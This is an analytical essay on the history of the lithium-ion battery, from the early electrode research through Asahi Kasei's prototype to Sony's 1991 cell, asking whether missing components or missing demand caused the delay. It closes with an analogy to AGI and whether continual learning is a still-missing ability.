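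The difference was the solid electrolyte interphase (SEI), the same kind of film that forms on lithium metal. When a graphite anode is first charged, the electrolyte starts to break down as the anode's potential falls below 0.8 V. If the electrolyte contains enough ethylene carbonate, the products stick to the graphite and form a dense layer of lithium carbonate, lithium fluoride and lithium oxide, with a looser layer of organic compounds on top. The film blocks electrons, so the electrolyte beyond it stops decomposing. It lets lithium ions through without the solvent molecules around them. By the time the potential drops below 0.25 V and lithium begins to fill the graphite, the film is already protecting it.

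The film permanently uses up some lithium, and Fong and colleagues found that the amount of decomposition is proportional to the carbon's surface area. Asenbauer and colleagues cite measurements showing that the film is about 7 nanometres thick on the flat faces of graphite and 35 at the edges. For a rough estimate, suppose that it averages 20 nanometres and consists entirely of lithium carbonate, which has a density of 2.1 g/cm³. If the graphite has a surface area of 1 m² per gram, the film on each gram would weigh 0.042 g and contain enough lithium to store about 31 mAh, or 8% of the graphite's capacity. With 5 m² per gram, it would take up 41%. In a finished battery this lithium has to come from the cathode, and graphite that keeps splitting can use up the whole supply because it keeps creating new surface.

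Ethylene carbonate and propylene carbonate differ by a single methyl group (a carbon atom with three hydrogens), and nobody predicted that the first would protect graphite and the second would destroy it. *History of the lithium-ion battery* attributes the solution to luck. Chemists have also had trouble explaining the difference. *Exploring the redox decomposition of ethylene carbonate–propylene carbonate in Li-ion batteries* (2021) used quantum calculations to study how the two solvents break down, and *Easy-peasy* (2024), an announcement from the Russian research university Skoltech, presented a new explanation 34 years after the Moli paper.

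Yoshino's team had included ethylene carbonate in a lithium-ion cell's electrolyte mixture in 1986, before the Moli group used it. The group's 1990 paper added a clear account of what the film did and evidence that graphite could be cycled in a liquid electrolyte without losing capacity.

None of the materials was new, so a graphite anode could in principle have worked in the late 1970s if someone had tried the right solvent. Chemists usually tested graphite in the solvent they already had, and its failure there looked like a fault in the graphite. In *Before Li Ion Batteries*, Winter, Barnett and Xu (2018) similarly conclude that, across the battery's history, making the components work together was often harder than improving any one of them.

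Sony's 1991 cells, the first commercial lithium-ion batteries, did not depend on any of this because they used coke in propylene carbonate, which Asahi Kasei's work had made possible. Ethylene carbonate is solid at room temperature, so before battery makers could use it, they had to thin it with a liquid that could withstand a 4 V cathode. Dominique Guyomard and Jean-Marie Tarascon reported a suitable mixture with dimethyl carbonate in 1993, and from 1994 almost all new lithium-ion batteries had graphite anodes.

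## How did Sony turn the prototype into a product?

Asahi Kasei had a cell that could survive crushing, but the company had never made batteries and had no way to manufacture the cell. It lacked even the machines for coating and winding electrodes, according to prog.world's *Who invented the lithium-ion battery*, a translation of an article by the journalist Charles Murray.

### What a laboratory cell lacked

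A chemist can press electrode powder into a pellet for a first test, as Basu did with his lithium-filled graphite. A phone battery needs much thinner electrodes. Its organic electrolyte conducts roughly a hundred times less well than the acid in a car battery, so ions would take too long to reach the middle of a pellet. Thin electrodes need a large area to hold enough material.

Battery makers therefore mix the powder with a solvent and a binder that glues the grains together, then spread this slurry on metal foil. They dry the coated foil in an oven and cut it into strips. A machine winds a cathode strip and an anode strip into a tight roll, with a separator between them, and the roll goes into a can with the electrolyte. If each square centimetre stores 3 mAh, a 0.9 Ah cell needs 300 cm² of each electrode, or a strip 4.5 cm wide and about 67 cm long.

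The coating has to be even along the whole strip. Where the anode is too thin to absorb all the lithium from the cathode opposite, the excess lithium deposits as metal and can grow into dendrites, the hazard that the carbon anode was meant to remove.

### Two hundred cells from Boston

Isao Kuribayashi, a research manager at Asahi Kasei, went to the United States to find someone who could build proper cells. In June 1986 he and a colleague arrived unannounced at Battery Engineering, a small firm in a converted truck garage in Boston. They brought cathode material, anode material and electrolyte in three containers, and asked Nikola Marincic, one of the founders, to turn them into C-size cells, the thick cylinders used in torches.

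Marincic charged $30,000 for 200 cells, and two weeks later the visitors flew home with them. The visitors had not told him where they were from or what the cells were for, and they asked him to keep the work secret. According to Murray, Marincic's employees learned only in 2020 that they had helped make the first pre-production lithium-ion cells.

The batch showed that an experienced workshop could put Asahi Kasei's materials into an ordinary battery format, but it was far too small to reveal rare faults. If one cell in 10,000 had a dangerous defect, a batch of 200 would have a 2% chance of containing one, while a factory making two million cells a month would ship about 200 defective cells every month.

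Asahi Kasei's directors still hesitated to enter a business they did not know. Kuribayashi took the cells to Sony.

### Who developed Sony's battery?

Sony made both batteries and the devices that used them. It had run a battery company, Sony-Eveready, with the American firm Union Carbide since 1975. According to Murata, the Japanese company that later took over Sony's battery business, the partnership ended in April 1986, when Sony-Eveready became Sony Energytec. Lacey (2023), in *A brief history of Li-ion batteries*, writes that Union Carbide had been reluctant to research lithium and that Sony started its own research.

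Sony's corporate history, as quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Asahi Kasei Struggles with Commercialization*, describes the battery as the company's own work and does not mention Asahi Kasei. In this account, managers reviewed six research projects every month and eliminated them one by one until a researcher announced success.

Kuribayashi's book gives a different account. In Murray's retelling, Kuribayashi visited Sony's camcorder division on 21 January 1987 and rolled one of the Boston cells across the conference table. Asia Business Daily, which also draws on Kuribayashi, puts the visit in October 1987. January is the more likely date of the first visit, since Murray gives an exact day. Several meetings followed, so October could be the date of a later one. Lacey adds that the companies signed a non-disclosure agreement that year and that Sony then concentrated on this type of cell.

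Scientists from Sony and Asahi Kasei visited each other's laboratories, but the sources disagree about whether the companies collaborated. Murray reports that Sony proposed a collaboration and Asahi Kasei refused. Yoshino's book, according to Asia Business Daily, describes joint development of a battery for 8 mm video cameras. Murray's version fits later events better. Sony's launch surprised Asahi Kasei's researchers, who had to obtain and examine Sony's cells to learn that the electrodes were cobalt oxide and carbon, something a full partner would have known.

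Sony had a lithium project before Kuribayashi's visit. Yoshio Nishi, who led its development, writes in *My Way to Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2009) that he returned to battery research in 1986 and concentrated on anodes of carbon and lithium. Flavell-While reports in *Yoshio Nishi* that Nishi's team tried loading graphite with lithium in advance, which worked but was impractical for mass production. This partly supports Goodenough's recollection that Sony had once planned to use such an anode.

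The team also considered taking the lithium from the electrolyte, but a cell cannot hold enough liquid. An electrolyte with one mole of lithium salt per litre contains 26.8 Ah of lithium per litre, and Sony's finished cell stored about 56 Ah per litre. Even a can filled only with electrolyte would have held less than half the lithium needed, which left the cathode as the remaining source.

Sony may have thought of a lithium oxide cathode much earlier. New Electronics' *Lithium ion remains the technology of choice, says battery pioneer* reports that Nishi told a seminar in London that the company had applied for patents on its approach on 4 July 1980, then found that Goodenough had applied first. In his own account, the idea came from Sony's silver oxide batteries. Silver moved in and out between the nickel oxide layers of their silver nickel oxide cathode, so lithium might do the same. But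 the one Sony patent from 1980 that Nishi cites there appears to concern the silver material. Without the text of the July application, that patent is weak evidence that Sony had a lithium cathode by then.

Sony's use of the same electrodes does not prove that it copied Asahi Kasei. The Oxford paper had been public since 1980, and Japan publishes patent applications after 18 months, so anyone could read Asahi Kasei's carbon patent by mid-1987. Still, Sony's engineers had handled a working cell with both materials about three years before they announced their own. They must have learned from it which of their projects deserved the most effort, even if they might have reached the same combination without it.

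Nishi calls the battery "not an original invention but a novel combination of already known technologies." He cites five earlier patents and papers on carbon anodes but leaves out Asahi Kasei's. In his 2017 history, *The Development and Future of Lithium Ion Batteries*, George Blomgren credits Asahi Kasei with discovering the system and Sony with developing it. That division fits the evidence best. Yoshino accepts that Sony was the first to commercialise the battery, though he says he does not know exactly how Sony developed it.

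### The engineering, 1987–1989

Sony's own sales division protested against Nishi's project. Many battery companies considered lithium-ion premature and expected nickel–metal hydride to be the next rechargeable battery.

He had spent the previous twelve years on materials for loudspeakers, headphones and microphones, and some of what he learned also applied to batteries. Sony's binder was polyvinylidene difluoride (PVdF), a plastic he had used in loudspeakers because it moves when a voltage is applied. He had also learned to keep water down to a few parts per million while making another loudspeaker plastic. Battery electrolyte must be kept similarly dry, because the salt in Sony's cell, lithium hexafluorophosphate, reacts with water to form corrosive hydrofluoric acid.

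The usual recipe for the cathode powder, which heated cobalt oxide and lithium carbonate at 950 °C, produced grains that were too fine. Because the fine grains had a large total surface, all the grains in one area of a crushed or short-circuited cell could react at once and start a fire. Nishi's team made coarser grains by starting from pellets of the two ingredients. They added a plastic resin dissolved in water and used slightly more lithium carbonate than the reaction needed.

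Lithium takes longer to cross coarser grains. If their diameter grows from 1 to 10 micrometres, the surface per gram falls to a tenth, but the crossing time rises a hundredfold, from about 2 seconds to 200 at the diffusion rate the Oxford group measured. That is still short enough for a battery that runs for an hour or more.

Sony could coat electrodes because it made magnetic tape. A tape factory spreads a slurry of magnetic powder on a long plastic film, dries it, cuts it into strips and rolls them up. A battery factory does nearly the same with metal foil. Blomgren writes that within a few years Sony combined its tape division's film coating with its battery division's electrochemistry.

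Organikos' *Is This the New Super Battery?* (2015) attributes Sony's supply of coating machines and technicians to luck. Compact discs were cutting into cassette sales, so both stood idle just when the battery managers needed them. The article places this after the battery went on sale in 1991, which is too late, because Sony needed coated electrodes before it could sell any cells. Murata's plant history says lithium-ion production started in 1991 at Koriyama, a factory that opened in 1975 as Sony-Eveready.

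The tape lines gave Sony an advantage over Asahi Kasei. Yet-Ming Chiang, a materials scientist at MIT, told Fortune (2015) that most battery factories use the same process because Japanese tape makers had already perfected similar equipment. He considers the process slow and expensive, and its adoption a historical accident. His start-up, 24M, was developing a different process, so he had an interest in criticising the old one. The process still worked well enough in 1991, and nobody had to invent a new kind of machine.

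To limit the remaining fire risk, Sony added several safety devices:

- a vent that releases gas before the can bursts
- a separator whose pores melt shut, like Yoshino's
- an element whose electrical resistance rises as it heats up, which reduces the current
- a link that disconnects the cathode if pressure builds up inside the cell

Sony could not control how other companies used its cells. In the early years, its battery engineers joined sales staff on customer visits to explain to phone and computer designers what they could and could not do with the cells.

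### Licensing the Oxford patent

In 1989 a Sony executive called Harwell about licensing the Oxford patent. The laboratory had left it unused for eight years, and its scientists at first could not think which patent he meant, according to Battery Technology. Murray reports that they were unsure how large the market would be, and that some older scientists doubted whether a British atomic laboratory should share its secrets with a Japanese company. They eventually agreed to a licence.

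Nishi described the licence as exclusive, which would explain how Sony could sub-license the patent to more than two dozen other Asian battery makers, as Murray reports. Companies that wanted to use the Oxford cathode then had to pay Sony, their competitor.

In his first-hand account in Periodic, Wiseman writes that Sony's challenge over his Brussels talk was still open in about 1994, after the deal, and that the royalties started to come in only after the challenge failed. This contradicts Asia Business Daily, which writes that no patent disputes arose after the launch.

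Murray estimates that Harwell earned at least $50 million from the patent, and possibly more than $100 million. Harwell's actual income from it is unknown, but the estimate is consistent with Wiseman's figure. Sony later sold its whole battery business to Murata for 17.5 billion yen, or about $126 million, so Harwell may have earned nearly as much from one patent.

### The 1991 cell

Sony announced the battery in 1990 and named it "lithium-ion." According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the cell that followed could charge to 4.1 V and stored about 80 Wh/kg and 200 Wh/L.

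The comparison below, with details of the earlier design from the Academy and *History of the lithium-ion battery*, shows how much Sony kept.

| Part | Asahi Kasei's design of 1985 | Sony's cell of 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Anode | Carbon fibre, later petroleum coke | Petroleum coke |
| Cathode | Lithium cobalt oxide, typically with a little tin | Lithium cobalt oxide, in coarser grains |
| Salt | Lithium perchlorate | Lithium hexafluorophosphate |
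| Solvent | Propylene carbonate | Propylene carbonate |
| Binder | Polyacrylonitrile | PVdF |
| Separator | Polyethylene or polypropylene | Polyethylene |

Sony kept both electrodes and the solvent. Its changes made the cell safer or easier to produce. The new salt, for example, replaced the perchlorate that had worried Exxon, though it required a drier factory.

Sony's first product was only a modest improvement on its rivals. Nishi writes that the first cells were only slightly better than nickel–metal hydride. Lacey reports that Sony announced nearly three times the energy density of nickel-cadmium. Sony's cells had 80 Wh/kg, so that would mean nickel-cadmium had about 27 Wh/kg, which is too low for good cells of the time. Someone may have confused energy density with voltage, since Sony's cells had three times the voltage of nickel-cadmium (3.6 V to 1.2 V).

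Production also started small. Murata dates it to 1991, while a Sony press release (1994) says mass production began in 1992. Both dates can be right if the first year's output was limited. In November 1994, Sony was planning to double its capacity to two million cells a month by the end of the year.

Asahi Kasei gave up developing the battery alone and formed a joint venture with Toshiba. The Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan says Sony beat the venture to market by nearly a year, but Murray dates Asahi Kasei's entry to 1993, which would make the lead closer to two years.

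### Was the first device a phone or a camcorder?

Many accounts, including Asia Business Daily and TechSpot's *Sony Handycam CCD-TR1*, name Sony's CCD-TR1 camcorder as the first device to use the company's lithium-ion cells. Murata says that the cells first went into mobile phones in 1991. Its explainer, *Even a Nobel Prize! The history of the spread of lithium-ion batteries*, also puts phones first, followed by portable audio and laptops, but doesn't mention camcorders.

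The cell sizes help decide the question. Battery makers name a cylindrical cell by its dimensions, so a 14500 is 14 mm wide and 50 mm long. Lacey writes that Sony began production in 1991 with the 14500 and the 20500, and developed the 18650 later for the CCD-TR1 camcorder. Sony made the cell 65 mm long so that an adult could hold the camera in one palm, and 18 mm wide because that was the largest safe diameter. If Lacey is right, the camcorder's cell did not exist when production began. Organikos also dates the camcorder two years after the first cell.

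A phone therefore probably came first. Yoshino confirms that a few first-generation mobile phones ran on two lithium-ion cells in series, though he gives no model or exact year. The camcorder is easier to remember because Sony sold it under its own name and in large numbers.

### Hard carbon and graphite

Coke swelled as lithium entered it, which reduced the cell's performance. For its second-generation cells, Sony switched to hard carbon, a highly disordered carbon that does not turn into graphite even at very high temperatures. Hard carbon does not swell in the same way, and under the right conditions it can hold more lithium than graphite.

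The carbon's hardness nearly spoiled the start of production. In the laboratory, Nishi's team had heated the carbon to 1,100–1,200 °C and then ground it. Grinding it was hard work, so for the factory they decided to grind it first and heat it afterwards. The resulting powder took up less lithium and barely stuck to the binder, and they discovered this only on the day of the new line's opening ceremony. Nishi skipped the ceremony and shut himself in the laboratory. A better binder eventually solved the problem.

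According to *History of the lithium-ion battery*, hard carbon raised the energy density from 80 to 120 Wh/kg. This can be checked against Sony's 1994 press release, which lists a cell that stored 9 Wh and weighed 80 g, or about 112 Wh/kg.

Nishi later regarded hard carbon as a mistake, telling the London seminar, "We took the wrong route." Sony had compared anodes by charge per gram, but a device needs energy, which also depends on voltage. The potential of hard carbon rises steadily as lithium leaves it, so the cell's voltage falls steadily during use. Many phones switched off below 3.0 V, which would leave 29% of the charge unused in a cell whose voltage fell evenly from 4.2 V to 2.5 V.

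Graphite releases most of its lithium at nearly constant potential, so the cell stays above 3.0 V until it is almost empty. Sony's customers moved to graphite once ethylene carbonate had made it usable, and Lacey dates Sony's own graphite cell to 1994. That cell, Sony's third generation, reached 155 Wh/kg, nearly twice as much as the 1991 cell, with the same cathode material.

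## Did missing parts or missing demand set the date?

The nineteen years run from Whittingham's working cells at the end of 1972 to Sony's first sales in 1991, but other starting points give a shorter wait. Eisler dates the titanium disulfide battery to 1976, when Whittingham published it, which leaves fifteen years. Brodd (2006), a battery consultant, counts ten years in *Factors Affecting U.S. Production Decisions* because he starts with Asahi Kasei's research in the early 1980s.

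Brodd, who interviewed more than 40 people in the industry for an American government agency, also divides the work on a new battery into five stages: testing the concept (one to three years), research (one to three), applied research (three to four), development (three to five) and pilot production (two to four). Together they usually take 10 to 19 years. Lithium-ion is his example of the fastest case. His slow example is the alkaline cell, the ordinary disposable battery, which chemists conceived in the late 1940s by replacing one metal oxide with another in an existing cell. An early version failed in the mid-1950s, and the product we know went on sale only between 1968 and 1970.

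*History of the lithium-ion battery* likewise treats about 20 years as normal for new materials, though it lists no other cases. A nineteen-year wait is therefore weak evidence that a part was missing, and we have to look at what happened in each interval.

### What each interval waited for

The first interval, from Exxon's cell to the Oxford cathode, lasted about eight years. For roughly half that time, few people outside Exxon knew enough about the battery to improve on it, and Exxon was working to turn its existing cathode into a product. After Whittingham's 1976 paper, Goodenough's group took only four years to develop the Oxford cathode.

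The next five years, up to Asahi Kasei's carbon patent, had two phases. Until the end of 1982, a high-voltage cathode existed, but nobody had paired it with a light anode free of metallic lithium. Once Yoshino thought to do so, he had a working cell within weeks. He then needed more than two years to replace its plastic anode with a suitable carbon.

The six years before Sony's 1991 product required no new electrode material. Asahi Kasei tested the cell's safety, had trial cells made and looked for a customer, and Sony did the engineering. Brodd's last two stages take five to nine years, so six years was near the fast end of that range.

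| Interval | What ended it | What was mainly missing | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–1976 | Whittingham's paper | Knowledge of the battery outside Exxon | 4 years |
| 1976–1980 | The Oxford paper | A high-voltage cathode | 4 years |
| 1980–1982 | Yoshino's pairing of the electrodes | Someone to connect two lines of research | 2½ years |
| 1983–1985 | The carbon fibre anode | A compact, durable anode | 2½ years |
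| 1985–early 1987 | The visit to Sony | Safety tests, trial cells and a buyer | 1½ years |
| 1987–1991 | Sony's product | Engineering | 4½ years |

By this count, finding the two electrode materials took six or seven years. Spreading and connecting knowledge took about as long, and so did testing and engineering.

*History of the lithium-ion battery* also attributes part of the delay to slow communication. Results can take months or years to appear in a journal, but scientists who talk to each other can share the same details in days. The two years in which Yoshino did not know about the Oxford cathode fit this explanation. But the article came from a research centre set up partly to speed up such exchanges, and it acknowledges that there are few examples to compare.

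The search for a buyer seems to have caused little delay by itself. Kuribayashi took the Boston cells to Sony only about seven months after commissioning them, although Asia Business Daily reports that Asahi Kasei did not know where its battery could be used and went some time without a customer.

The table shows what arrived last in each interval, but not why it took so long. A part can arrive late because it is hard to find or because few people want it enough to look. Demand could therefore have affected the timing long before anyone had a battery to sell.

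### The case for demand

Prices show how small Exxon's market was. Brodd reproduces a Japanese series in which lithium-ion cells cost $3.17 per watt-hour in 1991, although he gives almost $4 in his own text. At $3.17, the 0.04 Wh in Exxon's watch cell would have been worth about 13 cents. Selling cells for ten million watches a year would have brought in $1.3 million. Tiny cells cost more per watt-hour to make, so the real price would have been higher, but even ten times that revenue would have meant little to an oil company.

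Portable electronics created a much larger market. Manufacturers made 32 million lithium-ion cells in 1995, according to Brodd. An 18650 cell, the size Sony developed for its camcorder, stored about 4.7 Wh and cost $8 at that year's average energy density and price. If all the cells had been that size, sales would have totaled about $260 million. By 2003 the market was worth more than $3 billion.

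Yoshino says that demand for a rechargeable battery with an organic electrolyte began in the late 1970s and became strong in the early 1980s, when portable electronics came into fashion. Sony had a particular need for such a battery. Asia Business Daily says that after its Betamax video format lost to VHS, the company staked a great deal on small 8 mm camcorders, which then ran on nickel-cadmium batteries. A lighter battery made the camera smaller, so Sony could accept a high price per watt-hour. A pack of two 0.9 Ah cells would have cost about $21 in 1991, a small part of the price of a camcorder.

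### Five cells or two, three cells or one

Mobile phones are Yoshino's main example of demand. The chips in the first generation of handheld phones ran at 5.5 V. A nickel–metal hydride cell gives 1.2 V, so a phone needed five in series to reach that voltage. A lithium-ion cell gives 4.2 V when full and about 3.6 V on average, so a phone needed two.

Second-generation phones were digital and their chips ran at 3 V, so each phone needed either three nickel–metal hydride cells or just one lithium-ion cell. The table uses average voltages.

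| | 5.5 V phone | 3 V phone |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel–metal hydride | 5 cells, 6.0 V | 3 cells, 3.6 V |
| Share of that voltage the chips use | 92% | 83% |
| Lithium-ion | 2 cells, 7.2 V | 1 cell, 3.6 V |
| Share of that voltage the chips use | 76% | 83% |

The percentages matter because the simplest voltage regulators turn excess voltage into heat. In a 5.5 V phone with such a regulator, lithium-ion would have wasted about a quarter of its energy and nickel–metal hydride only a twelfth. Sony's first cells were only slightly better than nickel–metal hydride, so this waste could have cancelled their advantage. In a 3 V phone, the two batteries were equally efficient.

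Using a single cell also made monitoring simpler. When cells are connected in series, the weakest one limits the others, and lithium-ion cells do not tolerate overcharging, so the electronics have to monitor each cell. Yoshino says that the change to one cell greatly simplified the design of phones, which soon switched completely to lithium-ion.

Brodd's production figures fit this account. Output rose from 32 million cells in 1995 to 114 million in 1996 and 770 million in 2002. But the average price also fell, by 27% in 1996 alone, and by 2001 it was about a tenth of the 1991 price. The Asia Business Daily's *Where Did All Those 'EneLoop' Rechargeable Batteries Go?* credits the 1996 price cuts to Sanyo, which had begun to use cheap natural graphite. The same article says that Sanyo doubled the capacity of lithium-ion cells in 1994 with artificial graphite. That increase seems far too large,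 since average energy per litre rose by only 4% that year in the series Brodd reproduces.

The effects of lower phone voltages and lower prices are hard to separate, but both changes came after Sony's launch. Nickel–metal hydride was still the dominant battery in the first years after 1991, and most phones of the time suited it better. The 3 V phone therefore helps explain why lithium-ion spread so fast in the mid-1990s, but not why it went on sale in 1991 rather than 1981.

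### The case for parts

By 1988 at least one large customer, NTT, wanted a rechargeable lithium battery enough to buy Moli Energy's lithium metal cells. Moli had investors and a factory, and had planned to make 20 million cells a year, almost two thirds of the world's lithium-ion output in 1995. But it did not have a safe anode, and NTT had to recall the cells in 1989.

NTT's purchase shows that a market existed three years before Sony's product, but not that one existed in 1978, when mobile phones were still installed in cars. Yoshino recalls that even in the mid-1980s, a portable phone weighed around 3 kg and hung from a shoulder strap.

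South Africa offers a rough test of whether steady demand would have produced the battery sooner. Interest in electric cars faded elsewhere as oil became cheap again in the 1980s, but it lasted in South Africa because the country had little oil and faced a trade embargo over apartheid. According to Eisler, the country's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research began developing electric vehicle batteries in 1977 and continued for about fifteen years.

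The council had good access to lithium research. One of its chemists, Michael Thackeray, worked with Goodenough at Oxford in 1981–1982 and helped discover another family of oxide cathodes. Yet the council put most of its effort into a molten-sodium battery that ran at 250–350 °C. Daimler-Benz began testing a version in electric vehicles in the early 1990s, and in 1993 the council gave up battery research.

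The South African example has limits, because the programme was small and had chosen its chemistry early. It still counts against the idea that Exxon would have reached a lithium-ion battery if oil had stayed expensive. A longer crisis would have brought more money for research, but researchers could easily have spent it on a different battery.

### Exxon's market with Sony's cell

Suppose Exxon had had Sony's 1991 cell in 1978. At 80 Wh/kg, a 20 kWh car battery would have needed about 250 kg of cells. Lead-acid cells with the same energy would have weighed 500 to 670 kg, at the 30–40 Wh/kg that Eisler gives for the best vehicle batteries around 1990. But at $3.17 per watt-hour, the lithium-ion cells alone would have cost over $63,000, far more than an ordinary new car.

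The later history of electric cars supports this calculation. When Toyota launched the Prius hybrid in 1997, six years after Sony's cell went on sale, it used nickel–metal hydride batteries. Yoshino dates the use of lithium-ion batteries in cars from around 2010, and cars overtook portable electronics as the larger market for them only in 2017. Cathodes improved over those years, but a working cell already existed. For cars, the wait after 1991 was mainly for lower prices and for governments, especially China's, willing to promote electric vehicles.

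Exxon could still have sold Sony's cell for other uses. Nickel-cadmium batteries already powered portable equipment in the 1970s, and some buyers would have paid more for a lighter battery with three times the voltage. Military customers had long bought expensive batteries for special purposes. Sales would probably have started small and grown with the portable electronics of the 1980s. A complete cell in 1978 could therefore have brought the first commercial lithium-ion battery forward by several years, though not its mass market.

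Exxon might have given up anyway. It did not make electronics, and Brodd found that device designers kept their plans secret from outside battery makers until a product was almost ready. American battery companies were "on the outside looking in," whereas battery and device engineers in the large Japanese electronics companies worked together from the start. Brodd's interviewees were mainly explaining why American companies had stayed out of the business, and they had reason to blame the industry's structure. But Asahi Kasei's experience supports their account, since it had a battery but no devices to put it in, while Sony could use one at once.

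### Sony's market without the carbon anode

If camcorders and phones had arrived on time but nobody had found a suitable carbon, lithium metal would still have been unsafe, molybdenum dioxide would have given too low a voltage, and Yoshino's plastic would have been too bulky.

Without lithium-ion batteries, electronics companies would have used nickel–metal hydride, which stored roughly one and a half to two times as much energy per litre as nickel-cadmium, according to The Asia Business Daily. Most early handheld phones already ran on it. A 3 V phone would have been heavier and needed three nickel cells instead of one lithium-ion cell, but people would still have bought it. Strong demand for portable devices would have produced a better nickel battery, but not necessarily a lithium one.

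Sony's battery needed a carbon anode, but it probably didn't depend on the particular discovery made in 1985. Moli was already testing coke and graphite in the late 1980s, and Sony had tried graphite loaded with lithium. If Yoshino's team had never received the carbon fibre from Nobeoka, Moli or Sony would probably have found a usable carbon within a few years, and Sony might have launched its battery in the mid-1990s.

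Some of the demand for small devices in the late 1990s would not have existed without the 1991 cell. *Exploding the black box* (2017), a study of notebook computers, describes how the computers and their batteries shaped each other. Designers planned lighter machines once they could count on lighter batteries, and sales of those machines paid for further improvement.

### What historians blame

Eisler gives most weight to public policy and the way research was organised. Oil prices help explain Exxon's behaviour but have little to do with the date of Sony's product. California adopted the strongest American policy of the period, a rule requiring carmakers to sell zero-emission vehicles, in 1990, after Sony had developed its cell.

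Eisler's argument about research explains more. He writes that scientists who depended on grants needed quick results, and that gains in energy or power are much easier to demonstrate than gains in safety or durability. Researchers can measure a new cathode's voltage in an afternoon, but they need hundreds of cycles to show that an anode lasts. This fits the order in which the parts arrived, with the cathodes first and an anode safe and durable enough for customers last.

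Eisler (2017), in *Materials science, instrument knowledge, and the power source renaissance*, describes how petroleum displaced batteries from road transport in the 1920s and electrochemistry stagnated for half a century. No industry for advanced batteries existed until the early 1990s, so researchers learned little from factories. This history helps explain why so few people were working on the problem in 1972, but it explains less about the 1980s, when Bell Laboratories, Moli, Sanyo, Asahi Kasei and Sony were all working on lithium cells.

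Eisler also explains that the parts came together in Japan because companies there made carbon materials, plastics for separators and consumer electronics, often close to one another. Exxon had abandoned the rechargeable lithium battery, but its Japanese affiliate Tonen developed a polyethylene separator in the mid-1980s, and Eisler reports that Exxon eventually supplied around 35% of the separator market.

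*Long Hard Road*, Charles Murray's history of the lithium-ion battery, stresses how little interest industry showed in the technology before Japanese manufacturers used it in camcorders, laptops and phones. Battery makers turned down Goodenough's cathode, and Harwell left the patent unused for years.

Bell Laboratories is perhaps the best example of a company that did not recognize what it had. By 1986, five years before Sony's product, its scientists had tested both electrodes of the modern battery, a graphite anode and the Oxford cathode, though in separate cells. Its parent company sold telephones, so on paper it also had a use for the battery.

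Still, nobody had yet shown that one liquid electrolyte could suit both graphite and a 4 V cathode. Bell Laboratories may not have looked for one because it wasn't interested, but without such an electrolyte it could not have built a good battery just by combining its two electrodes.

### How much of the delay was a missing component?

Until 1985, it is fair to say that a component was missing. Nobody knew how to make a safe, compact, high-voltage rechargeable lithium battery, so no customer could have bought one. Moli's failure shows that money and a willing customer were not enough. After 1985, the missing component no longer explains the delay, because both electrodes existed and the remaining six years went mostly into testing and manufacturing.

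Missing demand directly caused very little of the wait, perhaps a few months while Asahi Kasei looked for a customer. Its indirect effect was larger because it influenced how many people were searching and what they were searching for. If camcorders and mobile phones had been selling well in 1976, more companies would have read Whittingham's paper with a portable battery in mind. Brodd's fastest schedule of ten years would then have led to a product around 1986. On that rough estimate, stronger demand could have saved about five of the nineteen years.

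The estimate is optimistic about how quickly anyone would have found the right anode, but not absurdly so, because the materials were available. Chemists didn't yet know that these materials would work, or in which electrolyte.

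## Does AGI still lack components that have to be discovered?

Some AI researchers think AGI is where the lithium-ion battery was before 1985, with a necessary component still undiscovered. Their argument has three premises:

1. AGI needs several distinct abilities.
2. Present methods cannot supply some of these abilities at any scale.
3. Each missing ability needs its own discovery.

"Present methods" mainly means large language models, which are neural networks first trained to predict the next piece of text, called a token, in an enormous collection of writing. They are then trained on tasks through reinforcement learning, which rewards each success. "Scale" means the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power used in training.

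The clearest evidence that AGI needs distinct abilities would be a system that excelled at nearly everything but still could not do the work because it lacked one ability. If the system could use a strength to make up for the weakness, the missing ability would be useful but not necessary. The best evidence that present methods are limited would be an ability that does not improve as models grow, ideally with a mathematical reason why it cannot. An ability that improved from nothing within a few years would count against such limits. The idea that these abilities need separate discoveries would look wrong if one change produced several of them at once, or if more data and practice produced them without any invention.

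### A profile with a zero in it

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of cognitive skill. It uses ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on human intelligence tests. Each ability is worth ten points, so a score of 100 would be AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

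| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

This table has evidence for both sides. GPT-4 scored zero on reasoning, vision, hearing and storing new memories. Two years later, GPT-5 scored 17 of the 30 available points on the first three, so anyone who had called them missing components in 2023 would soon have had to revise the list. But the score for storing new memories stayed at zero.

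Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system could earn nine points for speed yet be unable to retain anything between sessions, and he doubts that such a system could be called generally intelligent. If we multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, GPT-5 would get zero. Multiplication suits a battery, because a cell with an excellent cathode and no anode stores nothing. Whether it suits intelligence depends on how far one ability can substitute for another. The psychological theory cannot settle this, because it describes how people differ, and a machine might do the same work with a different set of abilities.

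### Continual learning and long-term memory

Continual learning is an AI system's ability to keep learning lasting skills and knowledge from experience after training. A company normally stops changing a language model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, before releasing it. During a session, the model can use whatever fits in its context window, the text it can take in at one time. It loses that information when the session ends unless other software saves it.

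Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, called this the main obstacle to AGI in a 2025 essay. He compared it to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom plays once, makes a mistake and leaves written instructions for the next, so that no student ever plays well. Human employees become valuable over months because they absorb corrections and local knowledge, much of which is hard to write down.

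Written notes have nevertheless become more useful. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model stayed focused over millions of tokens and improved its results by using its own notes. In a test on Slay the Spire, a card game in which players build a deck as they go, being able to save and reread files improved Fable 5's play three times as much as it improved that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. The better model got more out of the same kind of memory, so ordinary progress can partly make up for the missing ability.

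The same game also illustrates what is still missing. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, it took six months for the best models to go from struggling at Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. That improvement came with new models that their makers had trained, whereas a human player would have improved by playing.

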